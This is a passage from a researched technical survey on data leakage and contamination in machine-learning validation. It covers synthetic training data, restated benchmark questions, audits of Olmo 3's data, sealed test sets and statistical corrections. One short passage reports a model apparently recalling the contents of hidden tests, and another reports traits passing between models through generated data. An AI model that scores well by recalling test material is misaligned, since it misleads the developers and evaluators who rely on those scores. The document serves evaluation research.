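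The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of its answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When that prompt was removed for the test, the same model named the wolf in only 12.9% of its answers. When the system prompt instead identified Qwen as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share rose to as much as 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that training, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

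Neither experiment measured a validation score, so the results aren't evidence that subliminal learning inflates validation scores. They do show that inspecting or filtering generated data can't establish that two datasets are unrelated. A similarity search would find nothing in common between lists of numbers and a question about animals. A provenance record would at least show that one model had produced both the training and the validation data.

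### When training on synthetic data works

Synthetic data can still be useful for training, and scores on it can be informative. Two studies from October 2026 examine when a model trained on generated examples can be expected to work on real ones.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, assume that an input has the same right answer, or the same odds for each answer, whether it is real or generated. What matters then is whether the generator covers the real cases. Suppose no kind of case is more than C times as common in the world as in the generator's output. Every kind of mistake is then at most C times as common too, so

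R_P(f) ≤ C × R_Q(f)

If C is 5 and the model gets 1% of generated cases wrong, it gets at most 5% of real ones wrong. Odunlami and colleagues prove a more general result for models trained on a finite number of generated examples.

The guarantee fails when the generator never produces some kinds of real case. A sufficiently flexible model can be right about every generated example and wrong about all the cases the generator leaves out, and no amount of generated data would reveal the errors. This can happen even when the real and generated distributions are very close by a common measure of distance. A weaker guarantee holds if the model's output and the true odds both change only gradually between similar inputs. The extra error on real cases is then at most the probability that a real case is too far from every generated example the model gets right.

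The paper shows that a network can do well on generated images and fail on real ones. In its experiment, four generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions, and networks were deliberately trained on correct labels for the generated images and reversed labels for the real ones. The resulting networks had error rates as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, as the paper says, but the network would pass validation on generated images.

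With ordinary training, error on generated images was a much better guide to error on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated images alone and compared their errors on generated and real test images. For each generator, designs with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images.

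This seems to contradict the February study, in which the generators with the best scores on their own images gave the worst results on photographs. But Odunlami and colleagues compared networks trained on the same generator's images, while Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared generators. Easy images raise the score of every network trained on them. This makes the generator look good but needn't change how the networks rank. The October images also followed descriptions of real photographs, so they probably covered real variation better than images made from a class name. A developer can therefore use generated validation data with some confidence to choose between networks, but not between generators. Even a strong correlation doesn't show how large the error on real photographs is, and Odunlami and colleagues conclude that validation needs real data.

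Coverage was also decisive in the other October study, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). It used conversations written by four language models to train small classifiers that take another language model's activations as input. The classifiers had to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. They were scored on 14 separate evaluation sets that the four models hadn't written.

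With 590 generated conversations and detailed prompts, the average AUC was 0.93 to 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.86 to 0.91 for harmful replies. For instruction following, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.93, depending on which model wrote the conversations. The same kind of classifier reached about 0.98 on all three tasks when trained on data from the evaluation sources, so the generated data were useful but not as good. The detailed prompts described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. A developer who didn't know what users would send couldn't write such prompts. With prompts that only defined the concept, the average AUC for instruction following was 0.71.

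Checkervarty also trained classifiers on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds, which is a way of withholding a category:

| Task | AUC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUC on other kinds, conversations from the evaluation sources |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Results on the generated conversations ranked the three tasks correctly, so a developer could learn from them that instruction following needs examples of every kind. But they overstated how well the classifiers handled an unfamiliar kind of conversation by 0.11 to 0.21, compared with results on the evaluation sources.

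## Synthetic training text that restates public test questions

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed, public sets of test questions. They don't split these questions off from the training data, so splitting by seed doesn't apply. But a model or program can later write training text that poses the same questions in different words, and developers can unknowingly train on these semantic duplicates.

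### How test questions get into generated text

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and language models train on web text, so a model asked to write exercises may reproduce test questions from its training data. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions that an OpenAI model wrote by the Self-Instruct method. They found restatements of 12.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. One of these problems is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the model could have written it without having seen HumanEval. A sample of ordinary code from the web contained restatements of even more of the benchmark, 18.9%.

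Synthetic text can also restate test questions when developers build prompts from similar questions. Many benchmarks come with a training set that developers use to generate more questions, and some of its questions may be nearly the same as test questions. In MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a training question asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and a test question asks how many are multiples of 11. Yang and colleagues found 79 such restatements in MATH's training set, equal to 1.6% of the test set, and 769, or 15.4%, in MathInstruct, a larger collection that draws on MATH.

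Rewriting web pages can also put test questions into training text. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, had GPT-4o mini lightly rewrite web pages as training text. For a second dataset, they collected questions from such pages and had GPT-4o discard the invalid ones and answer the rest, with its reasoning. If a page quoted a benchmark question, the rewritten page could contain the question in different words, and the second dataset could contain it with a worked solution.

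### Training on a reworded test

Yang and colleagues were the first to show clearly that training on restated questions can inflate a model's score. They used a language model to reword the questions of three benchmarks, rewording a question again whenever a check for overlapping text still matched it to the original. They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

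| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on translated test questions also raised scores. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese version of the test.

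These were extreme conditions. The training data restated every test question, and the models for MMLU went through it 16 times. Because no questions were left out, the experiment couldn't show whether the gains extended to questions that weren't restated.

A search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the reworded questions, partly because Yang and colleagues had kept only rewordings that escaped such a check. Their detector uses embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, then prompts a strong language model to judge whether any of them restates it. On reworded and translated questions from three MMLU subjects, it achieved F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99. However, the unrelated pairs in that trial were random, which made them easier to reject than the similar but distinct questions that a real search turns up.

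### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Few developers publish the data used to train their language models, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. They computed embeddings for all of the fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the much larger pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total, and ranked these texts by cosine similarity to each benchmark question. A language model then judged 100 pairs from each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the top 0.1%. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

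All the test problems in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of 468 contest problems from the website CodeForces. The search found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, had a simpler fault, since at least 49.5% of its test questions were in the training data word for word. (The Olmo team has since corrected this.)

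Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This definition covers much more than reworded questions. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but the same algorithm solved both. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a model trained on the duplicate would still have to make that conversion to solve the MBPP task.

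By this definition, a newly written beginners' exercise would probably also have duplicates in the training data, so the 100% for MBPP is not a leakage rate.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed some true duplicates. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. But false alarms push the figures up, and they matter more when one duplicate among hundreds of pairs is enough to count a question as duplicated. For CodeForces, the search confirmed 1,150 duplicates among as many as 234,000 pairs, or about 0.5%. The researchers checked the judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of that size. The results for the single closest match are more reliable, and they show a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems and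 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by dividing each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and testing it on the original questions from both halves. The semantic duplicates for MuSR were new stories with the same underlying logic and solution. For MBPP, they were alternative programs for the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote reasoning for the training examples.

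The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own data that were most similar to the benchmark questions without being duplicates. They tested each model on a control benchmark from a related field to see whether any gain carried over.

| Benchmark and training examples | Accuracy, half with duplicates | Accuracy, half without | Accuracy, control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
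| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar text | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| **ZebraLogic**, no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Similar text | – | 22.9% | – |
| **MBPP**, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
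| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points, and by just as much on mysteries with no duplicate in training. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

The results differed on the other two benchmarks. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on both halves, but raised it even more on the control, HumanEval, so the model seems to have become better at programming, not just at MBPP problems. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic hardly helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. That result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

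The control benchmarks are weak evidence that the MuSR and ZebraLogic gains were shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, not logic puzzles.

The comparison with similar text is also weaker evidence for MuSR than it seems, because even the closest texts in Olmo's data weren't very similar to the mysteries (the highest cosine similarity was about 0.4). A better comparison would use new mysteries in the MuSR style that match no test question. Training on those would probably raise accuracy too, since accuracy rose by 20 points on the half of the test without duplicates, where the training examples were just other mysteries of the same kind.

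Some of the gain came from the quality of the reasoning in the training examples. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reasoning, accuracy reached 81% to 83% instead of 86% to 87%.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In these experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a rate estimated from Olmo's data. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates, which implies that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001) duplicate any given problem. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was as follows:

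| Model | Mysteries with duplicates, ordinary data | Same mysteries, duplicates added | Mysteries without duplicates, ordinary data | Same mysteries, duplicates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5% | 69.4% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 73.6% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The gain on mysteries without a duplicate was 10 to 11 points, between two thirds and three quarters of the gain on mysteries with one. Rescoring a model on only the questions with no related item in the training data, which works for the bird photographs, would therefore leave most of the gain.

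The models would probably do as well on new mysteries from the same story-writing program, so the higher score is a fair measure of that narrow ability. But people usually read such a benchmark as a measure of general reasoning, and the score is too high for that.

The result for Olmo is the least certain of the three. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference on the mysteries without duplicates. Part of the later gap arose because accuracy with ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. All three gains were statistically significant, but those tests compare answers to the same 125 questions and don't measure how much the results might vary between training runs.

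The rate is also doubtful for MuSR. It comes from beginners' exercises, which people constantly write and rewrite, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. For CodeForces, the search found only a few duplicates per problem among roughly 350 million texts, although it examined only the closest matches. The estimate looks high even for MBPP. Multiplied by the 257 problems in the test set, it would mean that about one training example in ten duplicates an MBPP problem, unless many examples duplicate several at once. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per question can raise a score, but not that duplicates raised Olmo's published scores.

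### Why other audits find almost nothing

Two other papers from 2026 report negligible contamination in synthetic training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, questions and answers, and mathematics problems. They flagged any document that shared a ten-word sequence with a question from their evaluation benchmarks. The rewritten text had 735 flagged documents per billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 841 in the original web text. In the worst case, they flagged 0.057% of the documents.

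That percentage counts training documents, not test questions, so it is not a leakage rate. The worst case had 5,991 flagged documents, enough to cover every question in several benchmarks if each document matched a different question. Rewriting breaks up word sequences even when it keeps the content, so the fall from 841 to 735 does not show that rewriting removed test questions.

In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 9,225 advanced problems from a list of topics. They compared each problem with the most similar question in each of two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They measured similarity as the share of the two questions' word sequences that occur in both, then averaged it across all the problems. With eight-word sequences, the average was zero for GPQA-Diamond and 0.00000789 for Humanity's Last Exam. A single exact copy would have raised the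 average to about 0.0001, so the dataset contains no exact copies of questions from either benchmark. But a thorough paraphrase might share no eight-word sequence with the original question, in which case it would not raise the average.

Zhu and colleagues have better evidence in their other results. Training on these problems raised a small model's score on the November 2025 Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament from 57.3% to 67.0%. The version of GPT-5 that wrote the problems dates from August 2025, so it can't have reproduced the tournament's questions from its training data. The gain could still have come from older problems with the same solutions, or from practice with the format.

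Both papers can be right about shared word sequences while semantic duplicates remain. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several standard filters to the duplicates they had confirmed and counted how many each would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 50 characters (used for GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-word sequences (used for GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
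| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Procedure used for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.52%. Filters may remove more from raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered this training data, which probably removed some of the more obvious matches. Many of the remaining pairs also share only an algorithm, so a filter based on wording can't be expected to find them.

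### What a better check costs and misses

The better check combines embeddings with a language model as judge, as both Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues did. Computing embeddings for 260 GB of text, a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, took about two days on eight H100 processors, or 384 processor-hours. Covering all of that data would take some 38,000 processor-hours. At the same speed, the 486 billion tokens that Niklaus and colleagues released would need roughly 3,000 processor-hours, around a fifth of the 14,700 or so it took to generate them.

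The judge adds to the cost because it has to check many pairs, up to 500 per test question in the Olmo search. Yang and colleagues saved money in their audit of CodeAlpaca by judging only the closest training example for each question. Doing the same in the Olmo data would have found a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems instead of 75.9%. A smaller judge also saves money. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small models on about 13,000 labelled pairs each, and these found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates in a held-out set, with few false alarms. But the larger judge supplied the labels, so the small models probably share its mistakes.

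Even the full procedure misses duplicates whose embeddings are far from the test question's, and translations are a particular risk. One embedding model that Yang and colleagues tried found most reworded English questions but almost none of the Chinese translations, while a multilingual model found nearly all of the translations. The judge is also less reliable when the resemblance is looser. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) reports a small trial with planted examples in which Yang and colleagues' method had an F1 score of 0.81 on paraphrases but 0.55 on questions that were only conceptually similar.

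A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't search that model's original training data, so a clean result covers only the data the developer added. The check also detects only duplicates of individual test questions, so it would pass new questions in the same style as the benchmark. In the MuSR experiments, such questions raised the score almost as much as duplicates did.

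## Collecting validation data from outside the training pipeline

A developer who can't trace every link between the training data and a held-out set can collect new validation data instead. The independence of these data depends on their source, so it doesn't require correct family identifiers or a similarity search that catches every copy. But data can be new in several ways, and which ones matter depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

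### From the claim to the source

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises developers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use, such as the record, the patient, the device or the medical centre, and then to test on new units of that kind. A bird classifier for one photographer's archive needs test photographs from new occasions. An app for the public needs test photographs taken by other people, with other cameras and in other places. A model that will read scans from unfamiliar hospitals needs test scans from new hospitals, even if the original hospital can supply a thousand new patients.

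The table lists five sources, roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest.

| Source | Claim it can support | What it may still share with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Originals set aside before augmentation | New examples from the same collection | Collector, equipment, unrecorded relatives |
| Later data from the same source | Future cases at the same place | Returning people, equipment, labelling habits |
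| Another source or site | Cases from new places | Reused public files, people who appear in both |
| Examples by writers who haven't seen the seeds | New kinds of request | Textbooks and websites that the writers know |
| Live cases | The model's actual use | Returning people |

### Untouched originals, later data and live cases

Unmodified real records from the existing collection are enough for validation when future cases will resemble that collection. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, trained patent classifiers partly on text from language models, but used the same 2,050 real patents for validation and 2,051 for testing in every experiment. Because several records can describe one invention, they removed records that matched across the sets, either by invention or by near-identical wording. They also ran the wording check on generated documents,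 which could otherwise have introduced the text of a test patent into the training data. All the patents still came from one labelled collection, so the scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on patents labelled by another organisation.

Cases that arose after training ended are safer for validation because they can't have been seeds for augmented or synthetic training data. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a test on lung cancer slides that did not exist when the researchers finalised their model. They ran the test as a silent trial, in which a model processes live cases but clinicians don't see its answers. Hiding the answers also keeps the model from influencing the diagnoses later used to score it.

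Scores often fall in silent trials. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial in which the system looked for side effects of cancer treatment in 884 clinical notes. The system's overall F1 score was 0.76, lower than on older notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. Leakage in the earlier test would produce a similar drop by inflating the earlier score, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

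Patients also return, so a note from July may belong to someone whose January notes were in the training data. If the claim is about new patients, the developer still has to compare patient IDs with those in the training data.

### Another site

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUC was on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals than in internal validation. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. A test at one new hospital therefore shows only how a model performs there, and a claim about new hospitals in general needs tests at several.

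A validation set from an outside source may still overlap with the training data. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) audited an outside benchmark and found that 26 of its images showed the same tissue as images in the models' training data. Comparisons of whole images had missed most of these matches because the text on the scanner's screen differed between versions and the benchmark stored images in both left-right orientations. Comparing only the central area of tissue revealed them. Nine images matched none of the training images, but they could still come from people in the training data, because the benchmark doesn't identify its participants.

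### Newly written examples

For language models, a developer can ask people to write new questions. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy with 142 questions, of which 30 are public and 112 sealed. Across 28 models, accuracy was 72.0% on the sealed questions and 68.3% on the public ones, so the public questions were no easier, though according to the paper this isn't a test of contamination. If future models do better on the public questions than on the sealed ones, a likely reason would be that they were trained on the public ones.

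Validation data from outside the training pipeline can contradict a developer's internal results. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) describes small text classifiers whose internal development sets overestimated their scores on private tests by 5.6 to 7.1 points. A new training recipe raised the internal scores of both model sizes but lowered their private scores. The larger model's drop was not statistically significant, so the private tests cast doubt on the new recipe but did not prove it was worse.

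Changing the numbers in an old question doesn't produce an independent one. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new versions of known mathematics problems that required the same computation with different inputs. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. But the new versions were derived from the originals, so a model that had memorised the method could still benefit.

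Screening new questions with models also affects the score. *ARCH-B* (2026) screened its questions with four models. Other models later scored 59% on questions that two of the four had answered correctly, but 29% on questions that all four had missed. A developer who keeps only the hard questions can still compare models, but their accuracy no longer estimates performance on ordinary requests.

### When researchers rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

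In the best-known attempt to repeat a data collection, Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions as the original datasets. Models' accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its distribution. The rise in error then has three parts:

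error(S′) − error(S) = [error(D) − error(S)] + [error(D′) − error(D)] + [error(S′) − error(D′)]

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models to the old test set, the second is the change in distribution, and the third is chance. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. If tuning were the main cause, recent models' gains on the old set should have brought little gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the change in distribution, though they acknowledge that their results can't exclude a tuning effect of about the same size for every model. The near-duplicates in the old CIFAR-10 test set explain little of the drop there.

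A further experiment showed how easily the distribution can shift. For each ImageNet class, paid workers picked out the images that showed it, and Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers chose each image. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Average share of workers who chose the image | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
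| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three sets, even though the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all of them. The first set gave the main result because its images were most like the originals, which workers had chosen 71% of the time.

The gap persists in recent work. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs of 100 ImageNet classes correctly classified 77.1% of the usual validation images and 66.1% of those in the rebuilt set. A developer who sees an 11-point drop on freshly collected data therefore can't assume that leakage inflated the old score by 11 points. Comparing several models on both sets is more informative, especially if some of them could have exploited the suspected leak and others could not.

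### Labelling the new cases

People who label a validation set should not see the model's answers, which could influence theirs. The labels should also not come from a model that labelled the training data, because the two sets could then share mistakes, which inflated scores in E-Waste-Bench. When experts disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or the patient's eventual outcome.

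It is better to settle the cases on which labellers disagree and keep them, since the ImageNet experiment suggests that dropping them all makes the test too easy. In a check that others could copy, Recht and colleagues also mixed at least six images from the original validation set into each grid of 48, which showed how the new workers treated the old images.

### Sealing, consulting and replacing the set

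A new validation set stays independent only while nothing from it reaches the training data or influences the model's design. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law, has a public validation part, a sealed test part and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the test part if it leaks.

Prompts made from one seed should be published or sealed together. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 136 families of four prompts each, and it published 28 whole families and sealed the other 108. Publishing the same number of prompts at random would have left about half of the sealed prompts with a published relative.

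Sealed tests can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges checked by the hidden test of a music task, although the instructions didn't mention them. This is weak evidence by itself, because music textbooks give standard ranges for four voices. But the researchers flagged possible recall of hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks for this model, compared with 1 for its predecessor. Developers also lose some control over a sealed question when they send it to a model on another company's servers.

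Even without a leak, a held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 settings by validation score with choosing it by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the average result by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but by as much as 2.8 points on a small language dataset. The ranking barely changed when every model's settings were chosen by test score, but when only one model's were, that model overtook at least one other in 18 of 40 cases. These figures may understate the risk, because the 30 settings were random. A person who studies the errors after each test and adjusts the model could fit the test set more closely.

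Small improvements in validation score are the least reliable. In the muscle ultrasound competition, *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* found that one entry's large gains on the public leaderboard carried over to the private test, but its small ones didn't. The paper estimates that a public difference of 0.003 correctly identified the better submission only 60% to 70% of the time.

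One remedy is the Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. A developer can also set the decision rule in advance. The *AusClinBench* plan, written before any model was run, was to determine whether the leading model's accuracy was above or below 90%. It allowed a conclusion only if the whole confidence interval lay on one side of 90%, and otherwise required more test questions.

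A validation set needs replacing once it has leaked, once it has guided many decisions, or when the cases the model handles in use have changed. The old set can then become development data. Even a careful replacement may be easier or harder than the old set, so the developer should also run a few earlier models on the new set for comparison.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few human ones

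Sometimes new cases are plentiful but expert labels are scarce. Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic labels with a few human ones and uses the human labels to correct the automatic ones:

estimated accuracy = automatic score on the large set − (automatic score − human score on the small set)

Suppose a developer collects 10,200 new bird photographs and has a vision model judge whether the classifier named each bird correctly. An expert also checks a random 200 of them. The vision model marks 174 of those 200 answers (87%) as correct, but the expert accepts only 158 (79%), so the vision model overstates accuracy by about 8 points. On the other 10,000 photographs, it marks 88% of the classifier's answers as correct. Subtracting 8 points gives a corrected accuracy of 80%.

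The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

where p is the judge's score, θ the true accuracy, d the rate of disagreement, and n and m the sizes of the large and small sets. If the judge and the expert disagreed on 20 of the 200 photographs, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) would be 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the expert's labels alone. If they disagreed on 40, it would be 3.1 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

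Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, avoid that loss by multiplying the automatic scores by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, so with the best weight the estimate is no less precise than one from those labels alone, at least in large samples. They tested the method on five ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic score. The estimates were about as precise as those from 50% more human labels without the automatic scores.

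*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the correction is valid. The human-labelled cases must come from the same population as the rest, so an expert who labels only the clear photographs will measure the wrong correction. The judge must also not have trained on the human-labelled cases, because its errors on them would then look too small and the confidence interval would be too narrow. The method reduces the number of cases that people must label, but not the number that must be collected. If the 10,000 photographs came from an image generator and only the 200 from cameras, the correction from the real photographs would not apply to the generated ones.

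### Estimating the true error from generated examples

When real cases are scarce too, a generator might supply the missing ones, although a score on generated images can be far from the score on real ones. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, worked out when this can succeed. They divide the possible examples into small regions and prove that, with unlimited data,

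real error ≥ error on generated examples − (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p_K d_K)

where pᵢ is the share of real cases in region i, and dᵢ is the average difference in loss between a generated and a real example there. The estimate is therefore only as good as the generator. Within each region, generated examples must be about as hard for the model as real ones, or the bound is too low to be useful.

OSYN draws one region around each example in a small labelled test set, generates many examples, and keeps those that raise the bound most. When the loss is 0 or 1, a generated example can raise the bound only if the model is wrong on both that example and the real one at the centre of its region. OSYN therefore works much like reweighting the errors on the small real set, and the generator helps determine how much each region counts.

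In a simulation, the gap between OSYN's bound and the true error grew from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points as Hoang Thanh and colleagues moved the generator's distribution away from the real one. On bank marketing records, eight classifiers had an average true error of 10.5% and an average error of 20.5% on unselected generated records. OSYN's bounds were only 0.2 to 2.6 points below the true errors.

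The bank result depended on a generator that few developers who need the method could build. Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained it on 70% of all the data, the same large labelled set they used to compute the true error. Anyone with that set could measure the error directly, and a generator trained on only a few hundred examples would probably be worse. OSYN also gives a lower bound on the error, so it can show that a model is poor but not that it is good enough.

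Checking that generated examples look realistic isn't enough to establish the generator's quality. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) replaced some generated examples with copies of training examples. As the share of copies grew, the generated set mixed more closely with the real data but became less useful as extra training data. If the generated set were used to estimate a model's error, the copies would also make the estimate too low.

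## How many independent examples a validation set holds

A validation set can be completely separate from the training data and still consist of groups of related images. Suppose the bird developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 photographs before augmenting anything, then adds four altered copies of each, for a validation set of 1,000 images. The score isn't biased upward, because no training image comes from those 200 photographs. But the validation images come from only 200 photographs, so error bars calculated as if all 1,000 images were independent will be too narrow.

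### The design effect

The confidence intervals are too narrow by an amount that depends on how similar the classifier's results are within a family. Each image scores 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if not. The intra-family correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two images from the same family. It is 1 if the classifier always gets all versions of a photograph right or all of them wrong, and 0 if its result on one version doesn't help predict its result on another. At 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, a classifier that gets one version wrong has an 82% chance of getting any other version wrong, compared with 10% for an unrelated photograph.

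Let σ² be the variance of a single score and m the number of images per family. The variance of a family's total score is mσ² from the individual scores plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. For n images in families of equal size, the variance of the average score is therefore

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent images would give σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate.

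In the bird example, m is 5. With ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the effective sample size is 1,000/4.2, or about 238. At 90% accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.9 points, and the 95% interval widens from 88.1–91.9% to 86.2–93.8%. The 200 originals alone would have a standard error of 2.1 points, so the 800 copies add about as much precision as 38 new photographs.

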